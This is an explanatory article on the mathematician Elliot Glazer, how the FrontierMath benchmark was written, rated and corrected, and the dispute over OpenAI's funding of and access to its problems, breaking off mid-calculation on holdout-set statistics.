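# Elliot Glazer on building FrontierMath and OpenAI's funding of it

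## Who Elliot Glazer is and why FrontierMath was built

Elliot Glazer is a mathematician who led the development of FrontierMath, a collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that studies where AI is heading, released it in November 2024. None of the AI models Epoch tried at the time could solve more than 2% of the problems. FrontierMath became a popular measure of mathematical ability in AI, but also the subject of a dispute in January 2025, when it emerged that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

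Epoch AI now uses the name FrontierMath for a wider programme that also includes unsolved research problems and a set of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. The benchmark Glazer led is the part Epoch calls Tiers 1–4.

### Glazer's background

Glazer received a doctorate in mathematical logic from Harvard in 2023, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Elliot Glazer* entry lists the set theorist Hugh Woodin as advisor. Set theory is the study of collections of objects, especially infinite ones, and it supplies the axioms on which most of modern mathematics rests. *Interactions Among Principles of Choice, Forcing, and Measure Theory*, Glazer's dissertation, deals with principles that each look plausible alone but contradict one another. One is the axiom of choice, which allows a mathematician to pick one element from each of infinitely many sets even when no rule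 determines which. Another is that every set of real numbers has a well-defined size, which fits ordinary intuitions about chance but is false if the full axiom of choice holds.

Glazer's shorter paper *A choiceless box game paradox* (2022) is an example of this work. It starts from a puzzle that was already circulating online. A room holds an endless row of closed boxes, each containing a real number. One hundred players enter one at a time. Each may open as many boxes as they like, even infinitely many, but must then guess the number in a box that is still closed. Players may not pass on information. A strategy exists that guarantees at least 99 correct guesses, even though the players seem to have no information about the numbers they must guess.

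Before the game, the team sorts all infinite sequences of numbers into groups, putting two sequences together when they agree from some point onwards, and picks one representative from each group. The players then divide the boxes into 100 rows, one per player. Each player opens everyone else's rows and notes the point from which each row matches its group's representative. The player takes the latest of those points and opens every box in their own row except the one at that position, which is enough to identify the row's group. The player then guesses that the closed box contains the same number as the representative has at that position. The guess can be wrong only if the player's own row starts to match later than every other row, which can happen to at most one player.

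Picking the representatives requires the axiom of choice. Glazer proved that the usual axioms without choice cannot guarantee a winning strategy, even with three players and boxes that hold only 0 or 1. The paper's main result is an explicit winning strategy that doesn't use choice, for a far bigger room with one box for every set of real numbers. It works for infinitely many players, with at most one wrong guess. A later paper, *Global choice is not conservative over local choice for Zermelo set theory* (2023), compares a version of the axiom that handles each family of sets separately with a stronger version that supplies a single rule for all sets at once.

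None of this is AI research. The closest Glazer had come was recent work on the foundations of proof assistants, programs that check a mathematical proof line by line. The biography at the end of the launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024), mentions this work and a liking for inventing mathematical puzzles. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Epoch hired Glazer for the benchmark project in September 2024. The launch came about two months later, and Glazer is the first of 24 authors on the accompanying technical paper. David Matolcsi, a former olympiad medallist, called Glazer Epoch's "lead mathematician and the main developer of FrontierMath" in a critical essay on the benchmark in early 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. When Epoch organised a symposium in 2025 to finish a harder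 set of problems, it listed Glazer as the contact for mathematical questions.

### Why Epoch wanted a new test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models with one another and with earlier models. The comparison is useful only while the tasks remain hard and the models have not seen the answers. By late 2024 the standard mathematics benchmarks were no longer hard for top models, which scored above 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a set of problems from secondary-school competitions. A benchmark is called saturated when every leading model gets nearly everything right. The few remaining errors may then be slips or mistakes in the answer key, and a large advance in ability hardly changes the score.

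The other problem is contamination. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which can include benchmarks posted online with their solutions. A model may then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* compared this to having a "cheat sheet". The model's score rises, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell why.

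Epoch built FrontierMath to address both. The problems were meant to be new, unpublished, and much harder than those in earlier benchmarks. Epoch released five as samples and kept the rest private.

Because FrontierMath's problems are private, people who cannot see them have little idea what a given score means. Matolcsi, who knows competition mathematics well, wrote that a score of 60% would leave him with "no idea how to update" on how good the models were. Glazer agreed in his reply that the privacy made results harder for the public to read, and he was no longer sure that it justified "all the roundabout efforts we must engage in to explain it". He suggested that future projects might collect some 30 new problems a month, test all the models on them immediately and then publish them. The models would then have no time to train on the problems, and everyone could judge afterwards how hard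 the problems had been.

Epoch chose mathematics partly for practical reasons. Besiroglu and colleagues argued that it requires long chains of exact reasoning, in which each step builds on the one before, so roughly right answers are not enough. They also pointed out that a computer can check a mathematical answer, whereas checking answers in many other fields requires human judgement or an expensive test. Epoch AI's *AI in math* still makes much the same case.

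It was less obvious why Epoch should build the benchmark, since it was known for collecting data on AI models and the hardware that runs them. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, explained that Epoch takes on a benchmark if it expects the results to improve public understanding of AI, and that it thought a hard mathematics test would show how well AI could solve unfamiliar, difficult problems. Matolcsi argued that a test of general mathematical skill gives developers a number to improve and may simply speed AI up, whereas a test of dangerous abilities can at least warn people of a particular danger. According to Sevilla, Epoch is neutral on whether faster AI progress is good, and will do work that contributes to it if the main purpose is to inform the public. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the public can learn from a FrontierMath score, which depends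 on what solving the problems requires.

### Final answers, not proofs

Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, and a short program compares the model's answer with the correct one. This makes marking easy and consistent, but it differs from what mathematicians mostly do, which is prove things. Somebody has to read a proof to know whether its argument holds.

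Epoch AI could in principle have asked for proofs written for a proof assistant, which would check them automatically. Besiroglu said at the launch that some problems were hard to write that way because Lean, a widely used proof assistant, did not yet cover the relevant mathematics. Epoch AI conceded elsewhere that solving FrontierMath problems is "not quite the same as constructing original proofs".

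The restriction favors areas of mathematics that readily produce numbers. Number theory and combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, together made up about 34% of the subject labels on the problems, which the FrontierMath paper attributes partly to the format. The day after the launch, Eric (2024) opened a discussion among Lean users, *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...*, in which Heather Macbeth said she thought it would be good for the community to gather problems of similar difficulty where "the proof is the point".

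The other consequence is that a correct answer may demonstrate skill at calculation more than ingenuity. Matolcsi had helped choose problems for contests that accept only numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He wrote that the main idea in such contests is usually plain to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly under time pressure. He thought a problem with a numerical answer could in principle demand as much ingenuity as a proof, and he had heard that FrontierMath's creators tried hard to write such problems, but he suspected that many of theirs fell short. He had not seen the full set and inferred this from how models performed. OpenAI's o3-mini did well on FrontierMath and badly on his proof problems.

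The FrontierMath paper acknowledges a related weakness, that a correct answer does not show the reasoning behind it was correct. On one problem, a few simple simulations were enough to make an accurate guess. The paper takes the very low scores as evidence that guessing failed on nearly all the other problems. That was a fair inference in November 2024, but it weakens as scores rise.

### The launch and its reception

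Besiroglu and colleagues announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The problems ranged from heavy computation in number theory to abstract questions in algebraic geometry and category theory. Epoch said they typically took specialists hours or days to solve.

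Epoch tested six models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 2% of the problems, and OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o each solved 1%. xAI's Grok-2 Beta solved none. Live Science reported that the researchers warned against reading these results as a ranking, because the models solved so few problems that a single correct answer could noticeably change a score.

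Epoch said in its announcement that the models had "ample thinking time", and they could write and run code, look at the results and try again. On the Lean forum, however, Auguste Poiroux pointed out that each model had only one attempt per problem and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. OpenAI advised users of its o1 models to set aside at least 25,000. Claude, Grok and GPT-4o hit the limit on more than 45% of their answers. Poiroux considered this setup a cheap way to run the test and expected a higher limit to help every model, the o1 models most. The 2% is best read as what these models managed with one attempt and a low token limit, not as the most they could do.

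Comments by two Fields medallists drew much of the attention. Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He thought the only way to solve them in the near term, without a real expert in the area, was for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work with an AI and a good deal of algebra software. Timothy Gowers wrote that the problems "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and placed them at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems.

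Both were describing only part of the benchmark. The announcement stated that they had looked at "some of the research-level problems", but this was easy to miss, and Live Science left it out when it quoted Tao. Six weeks later Jason Rute, another member of the Lean forum, linked to a post by Glazer and told the others that FrontierMath was "not quite as difficult" as the two quotations had made it seem. About a quarter of the problems were at roughly IMO level but did not require proofs, and the quotations applied to the hardest tier. Readers who took a FrontierMath score to be the share of Tao's "extremely challenging" problems that a model could solve were therefore mistaken.

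Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the launch. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* quoted him as observing that models could handle complex closed problems set out neatly in the prompt, but struggled to carry out long sequences of work on their own. A harder set of closed problems would not measure their ability to do such work.

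A mathematician who later wrote problems for FrontierMath recalled in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) a feeling at its launch that it "would be safe for years" and that models would not get past 5%. Models scored 10 to 25% within months. Epoch AI wrote in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* that by the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems designed so that only top human experts could solve them.

### Main dates

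- 8 November 2024: Epoch announces FrontierMath. No model scores above 2%.
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announces its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%.
- January 2025: Epoch publishes a clarification of OpenAI's part in the benchmark, which *IMProofBench* (2025) lists among its references.
- May 2025: Thirty mathematicians meet in Berkeley, California, to complete Tier 4, a set of harder, research-level problems.
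- May and June 2026: An AI-assisted review flags fatal errors in about a third of the problems, as *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records. Epoch releases a corrected version, v2, in June.

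## How the problems were written, rated and checked

### From author to test set

Epoch AI advertised for problem writers in *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offering $300 for the easiest acceptable problem and up to $1,000 for the hardest. It expected a full-time writer to produce 30 to 100 problems over the project and earn about $10,000 a month. Epoch also advertised for a mathematician to guide the writers, track the mix of fields and difficulty levels, and run quality control, which is close to the job Glazer ended up doing. Effective Altruism NZ carried that advert as *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*.

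After a writer produced a new problem with an answer that a computer could check, other mathematicians reviewed it. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the reviewers checked that the problem was correct and unambiguous, looked for ways to reach the answer without doing the mathematics, and assessed its difficulty rating.

*Sample Problems in FrontierMath* reprints a public sample problem related to a conjecture by the mathematician Emil Artin. The conjecture concerns the order of a number modulo a prime, which is the smallest power of the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime. For the prime 7, the order of 2 is 3, because 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1 and lower powers do not. The order of 3 is 6. Artin's conjecture predicts how often a number has the largest order possible. The sample problem asks, roughly, for what share of primes the order of 2 is greater than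 the order of 3.

The exact version uses a modified order with a cutoff, x. It keeps the prime factors of the true order up to x and assumes the largest possible value for the rest. The solver has to find the value the share approaches as x grows, multiply it by a million and round down, which gives a six-digit whole number. A model could estimate the share by running a program that tests many primes, but each further correct digit takes roughly a hundred times as many. All six digits would take hundreds of billions of primes, and Epoch's current rules stop any program after 30 seconds, so the practical route is to work out a formula.

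During a test, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even if the argument was good except for a slip in the last line.

Epoch also tried to keep the problems out of AI developers' training data. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 signed a non-disclosure agreement. Scientific American reported that they had to communicate through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in case a language model scanned ordinary e-mail and learned from it. When Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, it ran the model through another company, Fireworks, "for data security", as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

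A new problem may still rest on published methods. Epoch considers web search fair because it can turn up useful theorems but not the answer. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which pooled many runs by different models, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch thought this was probably because it was the only model there with a web search tool.

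### The three difficulty ratings

Glazer explained the ratings in a thread on Twitter in December 2024, just after OpenAI announced its o3 score. The blog post *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes the main parts. Each problem has three ratings:

- **Background:** how much mathematics the solver must already know, from the level of an advanced secondary-school student up to specialised knowledge that most graduate students lack.
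- **Creativity:** how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas.
- **Execution:** how many hours it would take to compute the answer once the expert has those ideas.

The ratings determine a problem's tier. According to Glazer, about 25% of the problems were in Tier 1, at olympiad or undergraduate level, 50% in Tier 2, at graduate level, and 25% in Tier 3, at early research level. At the launch, Epoch AI called the hardest problems "research-level", but in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* it reserves that description for Tier 4 and says the lower tiers go up to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student.

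Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who contributed to FrontierMath, had described the same three qualities a month earlier in his blog post *FrontierMath* (2024). He wrote that a good olympiad problem requires a creative idea, takes little work once the solver has that idea, and depends on no specialised knowledge. The benchmark keeps the requirement for creativity and reverses the other two. Olympiad contestants have only pencil and paper, whereas an AI system can run programs and has been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so the problem writers had no reason to avoid long calculations or specialised knowledge.

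Chen thought this also made short answers workable. Many olympiad problems require a proof rather than an answer, and any answer is often easy to guess but hard to prove. If the solver has a computer, an author can instead ask for a number that only a correct algorithm will produce, as programming contests have long done. Chen conceded that such a number is not a perfect replacement for a proof.

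However, the ratings measure effort by human experts. A problem may be in Tier 3 largely because it draws on an obscure theory and takes a long calculation, neither of which is necessarily very hard for a language model. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* argues, in discussing o3, that models already knew far more mathematics than any one person and that o1 could carry out long calculations reliably, so creativity was the main barrier left. Such a Tier 3 problem might therefore be easier for a model than a Tier 1 problem that needs a clever idea.

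### Guesses and shortcuts

Epoch considered a problem "guessproof" if someone had less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. If all 300 problems met this standard, a model that guessed every answer would average fewer than three correct, or under 1%, compared with 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A FrontierMath score of even 10% would therefore be very unlikely to come from guessing.

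A correct answer can still come from something less than a full solution. A model can compute a few small cases, find a pattern and extrapolate it. Chen called this "engineer's induction" and wrote that the organisers were "pretty ruthless" in rejecting problems where they thought it would work. Not every author was equally careful to prevent guessing. A contributor who commented on Matolcsi's essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* had treated guessproofing as a critical constraint, but noted that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, admitted he had not fully taken it in. The commenter thought the problems "vary greatly in guessability".

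Glazer's own thread supports this. He wrote that most of the Tier 3 problems models had solved so far, and many of the Tier 2 ones, were solved through "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". Yet the launch announcement, which he co-wrote, had said that reviewers checked that shortcuts generally could not replace understanding. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* says that its author asked Glazer what he meant by shortcuts and had not heard back by publication. Without examples, it is hard to say whether he meant a pattern that happened to give the right answer or a plausible step that the model had not proved, which mathematicians often take when they explore a problem.

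### Making Tier 4

By April 2025 o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, could solve about a fifth of the problems, and Glazer had moved on to a fourth tier that would challenge even professional mathematicians. The new tier was to have 50 problems, two of them public. Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve, at least seven times what it had paid for an ordinary problem.

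The offer of payment attracted fewer mathematicians than Epoch might have hoped. Aravind Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, recalled that many did not know who was writing to them and dismissed the offer as not credible, or were not interested in the money. To speed things up, Epoch organised a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Glazer interviewed some applicants, who also had to propose a problem. Epoch covered travel and lodging and paid a stipend of $1,500.

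Epoch AI asked participants to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research, and then strengthen it with colleagues from nearby fields. The 30 mathematicians worked in groups on number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists a judge for each field, including Ken Ono for number theory and Ravi Vakil for algebraic geometry. The judges also assessed problems that other people had written for Tier 4 before the meeting.

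The rules were much the same as for the earlier tiers, except that if a solution involved heavy computation, the author also had to supply programs that started from standard knowledge of the field and reached the answer in under an hour on ordinary hardware. This requirement excludes a good deal of mathematics, and one geometer told Asok's group that interesting problems were quite difficult to construct within these limits. Most participants did not consider their problems research problems, because researchers often do not know whether a problem has a solution, let alone one that a computer can find in an hour.

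Research in Poland (2025) interviewed Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, who wrote one of the problems. The answer to his problem is a very large number, so that a model could not guess it, and the written solution runs to 13 pages. He called it "my buried scientific work". He estimated that a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month just to devise an approach.

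In Berkeley the participants spent most of the first day trying their draft problems on AI models. They read the models' reasoning traces, the written working before an answer, and learned what made a problem easy. Sometimes a model got the right answer by solving a much simpler problem that happened to have the same answer. Asok compared this to an exam answer that is right for the wrong reason, which would get a failing grade. In algebraic geometry, phrasing a question in algebraic instead of geometric language could change how a model responded, although specialists move easily between the two. In combinatorics the models applied standard methods well but got stuck when a problem needed several steps and some ingenuity, even with hints. The participants revised their problems accordingly and discarded many.

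Choosing problems that o4-mini fails can select for wrong official answers as well as for difficulty. Checking the model's answer against the key can't distinguish a hard problem from one with a wrong key, so Epoch was relying on its reviewers to do that.

### Press accounts of the Berkeley meeting

Most people who heard about the meeting learned of it from Scientific American, which called it "clandestine" and reported that the researchers "were stunned" by what o4-mini could do. Ono told the magazine that he had given the model what experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, "a good Ph.D.-level problem", and watched it produce a correct solution in about ten minutes. The article also mentions that Ono was a freelance consultant for Epoch. Live Science reprinted the article under a stronger headline, *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting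 in California*.

Asok's account, to which Vakil and four other mathematicians contributed, corrects several points. The meeting was by invitation but hardly secret, since Epoch had advertised it on social media. The non-disclosure agreement covered only information about the problems. Asok also thought the press had exaggerated by suggesting that models were faster or better than professional mathematicians. A calculator is faster at addition, and most mathematicians would regard even complicated algebra as far from the core of their work.

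Asok suggested why the mood in Berkeley may have been more excited than the results justified. Stories of problems that a model had "solved" spread between the groups, creating "a kind of echo effect", and confident answers full of the right technical terms can persuade people who have not checked the details. The participants had also chosen to come, and were more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. But he thought the models were good at finding references and writing code, and could identify useful intermediate results in areas with a large literature.

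Scientific American has since toned down its opening slightly. The Live Science reprint still describes o4-mini as answering "some of the world's hardest solvable problems", but the magazine now calls them only some of the field's hardest. Both versions report that the group found ten questions the model could not answer.

### Errors in the problems

Before the launch, Epoch gave a random sample of problems a second review and found that about 1 in 20 had errors that needed correcting. It considered this rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, and promised more reviews and larger rewards for people who reported mistakes.

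The first error to attract public attention was in the sample problem on Artin's conjecture. Matolcsi noticed in March 2025 that it made no sense as stated. For each cutoff x, the problem divides the number of primes for which the modified order of 2 is greater than that of 3 by the number of primes up to x. But the first count is not restricted to primes up to x and is probably infinite, so the ratio is not meaningful. The obvious fix is to count only primes up to x, but for those primes the modified order is the same as the ordinary one, so the cutoff in its definition has no effect. Matolcsi could not work out what the author had intended.

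The author agreed with Matolcsi that the formula was nonsense and thanked him, and Epoch corrected it on its website. But the author thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense, having heard that some models' approaches gave approximately correct answers. Those models seemed to have inferred the intended question from the context. Matolcsi found it more telling that he had spotted the mistake in five minutes, in a problem that had been public for four months. He took this as a sign that few mathematicians had read the samples closely. Epoch's reviewers had also missed the mistake, unless it was introduced after their review.

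In January 2026 Epoch fixed another misstated public problem. Several models had given 281718171540, the correct answer to the problem as written, but Epoch had marked them wrong because its answer key was for the problem the author had meant to write. That month Epoch also found that one Tier 4 problem was worded incorrectly and that the grading program for another had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. At the time, Epoch scored models on 48 private Tier 4 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

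Then Epoch used AI to review the whole set. On 11 May 2026 it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review it released the corrected version, v2, on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) give the number of corrections:

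| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Left in v2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

This is about eight times the rate that Epoch estimated at launch. Its change notes list the corrections but don't explain the difference. Epoch may have counted smaller faults in 2026 than in 2024, but that cannot explain most of the difference, because about a third of the problems had seemingly fatal errors. A more likely reason is that these problems are very hard to check. A typical one takes a specialist hours to solve, and a reviewer who has the author's solution can find it convincing without solving the problem independently. At launch, AI models were too weak to help much with checking. By 2026 they could attempt every problem from scratch, and people could investigate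 cases where the models' answers disagreed with the key.

Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of errors than the other tiers, so there is no sign that the reward for defeating o4-mini led to more faulty problems. But Epoch had to remove 14% of Tier 4, compared with less than 2% of Tiers 1–3, possibly because research-level problems are harder to repair.

### How the errors affected scores

An error in an answer key could help a model that makes the same mistake as the author. This should be rare on FrontierMath because the answers are guessproof, so a model is very unlikely to arrive at a particular wrong twelve-digit number by chance. Nearly every serious error therefore lowers scores. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect model would have scored about 67% on v1.

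In Epoch's October 2025 study of repeated attempts, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and ChatGPT Agent solved 49% in 16. GPT-5's many runs added only one problem that no other run had solved, and Epoch concluded that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the time. That figure's closeness to 67% may be a coincidence, but no number of attempts would have helped a model with a problem whose answer key was wrong, so errors in the benchmark must account for some of the limit Epoch observed.

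The errors also lowered strong models' scores by more points than weak models' scores. If the fatal errors were spread evenly, a model able to solve 15% of sound problems would have scored 10% on v1, while one able to solve 90% would have scored 60%. Since every model faced the same faulty problems, v1 could still rank them reasonably well, but it understated their ability by more as they improved.

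Other benchmarks have this problem too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of several physics benchmarks, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. On those questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47% to 79% after the auditors excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading. On three other benchmarks, the auditors examined 152 cases and attributed only four to model errors. Some of the rise may be due to the exclusions themselves, if harder questions are more likely to have flaws. This is less of a concern for FrontierMath, since Epoch repaired most of the faulty problems instead of dropping them, but it matters more for Tier 4, which lost seven of its 50 problems.

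## What OpenAI paid for and could see, and what Glazer said about it

### The terms of the deal

Nat Friedman, an investor and former head of the software site GitHub, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. For the full benchmark, Epoch approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, gives the main terms:

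- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. These 50 were to form a holdout set, which Epoch would use to check OpenAI's scores independently.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
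- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose that OpenAI was involved.

OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models whenever it liked. Its competitors had to rely on Epoch to test theirs and could see only a few public samples.

Epoch AI's *Funders* gives amounts for most of its grants and donations, but not for commissioned work such as FrontierMath. At the rates Epoch advertised to problem writers, 300 problems would cost between $90,000 and $300,000, not including reviewers and staff.

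### How the arrangement became public

Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its role before launching FrontierMath in November 2024, but only received it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3 and its record score of about 25% on the benchmark. The first versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI. On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch added a sentence thanking the company "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder reported. The new version still did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had copies of them with solutions.

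That came out in January 2025, after a post on the online forum LessWrong criticised Epoch for not telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding. In a Fortune article, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, Meyer (2025) described the post's author as an Epoch contractor. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply on the forum. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch published a fuller account of the contract a few days later.

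The two accounts differ on how far the contract was to blame. Besiroglu wrote that it "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and OpenAI's access to the data. But Epoch AI later stated that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch was free to mention an AI company but not to name it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some mathematicians that the money came from an AI lab, but not systematically. The contract explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them did not know that any AI company was involved, since Epoch could have told them that without OpenAI's consent.

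For the contributors, this was partly a question of consent. According to the LessWrong post, most of them had believed that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them. Like the later Tier 4 authors, they had signed non-disclosure agreements and had to keep the problems out of e-mail, so they could reasonably have assumed that these precautions applied to AI companies in general. The post argued that contributors should have known before agreeing to take part that their work might help a company build more capable AI. Some might have refused, or asked for more money than they would accept from a non-profit. By the time of an apology in January, OpenAI already owned the problems, so contributors could no longer make that choice.

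Others were more concerned about o3's score. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is close, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted the company to explain its business arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when Meyer's article came out on 21 January.

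### Glazer's statements

In a Reddit comment responding to the criticism, Glazer confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had the dataset, "which allowed them to evaluate o3 in-house", and said that Epoch had not yet independently verified the 25% claim. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reprints the rest of his comment. His "personal opinion" was that the score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset, and he thought the company had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances". But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it finished its own evaluation.

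He took the same position on X. The Decoder quoted him as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

Glazer thus distinguished his own belief from what Epoch could confirm. His belief was also fairly narrow, because a high-scoring model that did not train on the test may still have had far more computing power, or more attempts, than the models it is compared with. Glazer later acknowledged that Epoch did not know what OpenAI's higher scores meant.

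His remark about incentives drew the sharpest response. About a week later, the economist and Nobel laureate Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that Glazer was wrongly applying the norms of academic science, where a researcher caught lying could lose their career, to business. Romer argued that in a contest to dominate a market, a false claim only has to last until the company has an unbeatable lead. This is a good argument against treating a company's reputation as a guarantee of honesty, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lied. OpenAI also had some reason to expect scrutiny, since Epoch was free to test its models and publish the results.

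Glazer was more accurate than Besiroglu about the holdout set. Besiroglu had described a set, unseen by OpenAI, "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities", as though Epoch could already use it. Glazer wrote that Epoch was "currently developing" it. Epoch AI confirmed this, saying it was still finalising the 50 problems. Epoch had no such way to check the o3 score when OpenAI announced it, or a month later, though a reader of Besiroglu's apology might have thought that it did and had perhaps already checked the score.

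Glazer seemed to promise too much about what OpenAI would see of the holdout problems. He wrote that Epoch would evaluate o3 with OpenAI having "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems", and added, "This will be airtight." Days later, Epoch said that OpenAI would receive the problem statements and that only the solutions would stay secret. Romer concluded that Epoch's management had abandoned Glazer's plan, and predicted that Glazer would not be allowed to assess o3 independently.

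The two statements could both be true if Epoch tested o3 on the new problems before giving OpenAI the problem statements, since a model that OpenAI had already finished training could not have learned from them. But Epoch's clarification did not say which would come first, and the order would make no difference for later models, because OpenAI would have the problem statements while training those models. Romer's prediction was too pessimistic in one respect, as Epoch later tested OpenAI's models on held-out problems.

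### The agreement not to train on the problems

Besiroglu also said that Epoch had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Critics immediately asked why it was not in writing. This was a natural question because OpenAI owned the problems, and owners can normally use their property as they like. An Effective Altruism Forum user called bruce, who collected the statements from both sides, asked what Epoch had done to get a stronger agreement before it signed away ownership.

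A written promise would have been easier to enforce if someone, such as an OpenAI employee, had exposed a breach. But it would not have made a breach much easier to find, because outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data and contamination can happen without the developer noticing.

The other objection was that the promise covered too little, because a company can use a test to guide development without training on it. For example, researchers could build several versions of a model, run each on FrontierMath and continue with the one that scores highest.

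Frequent testing can raise the score in two ways. First, one version of a model may score higher than the others by luck. If ten versions each have a 20% chance of solving any one of 180 problems, the best of the ten will score almost 25% on average, although none of them is better than the others. The effect would be smaller in practice, because some problems are too hard for every version. A gain from luck would disappear on new problems. Second, frequent testing may help researchers find methods that make a model better at mathematics. That gain would carry over to new problems, so it would not make the score misleading. It would still give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, and it is what contributors who did not want to speed up AI development had most reason to resent.

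Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, answered for the company in posts that bruce reproduces. He denied that OpenAI had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said OpenAI had not trained on data derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it. According to him, the company downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

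If this is true, it answers both objections for o3's December score. Freezing the data first rules out training on the problems, and choosing the version first rules out picking whichever one happened to score best. The denial is specific enough that a former employee or leaked document could contradict it. But it relies on OpenAI's word, and it does not cover later models.

The dates give this argument some support. The version of FrontierMath that Epoch analysed for its launch dates from 22 October 2024, about two months before OpenAI announced o3. A larger version, with 180 problems, dates from 26 November, less than four weeks before the announcement. OpenAI may have received some problems earlier, but it had little time to build a model around them. The argument applies only to o3, since OpenAI had the problems throughout the development of later models.

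Besiroglu and McAleese both pointed out that AI developers benefit from uncontaminated tests. A company that trains on its best mathematics test can no longer use it to find out whether its next model has improved. This makes deliberate training on the problems less likely, but it is a weaker argument against using them to choose between models, because making that choice is one reason developers want a clean test.

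### What a holdout set can detect

A model that has learned the answers to the problems OpenAI can see should score higher on those than on the held-out ones, and Epoch can compare the two scores. But a model may also score lower on the 50 held-out problems because they happen to be harder for it.

Suppose that a model solves 25% of all 300 problems. If its chance of success is the same on both sets, the typical size of the gap that chance produces (the standard error) is

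√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067,

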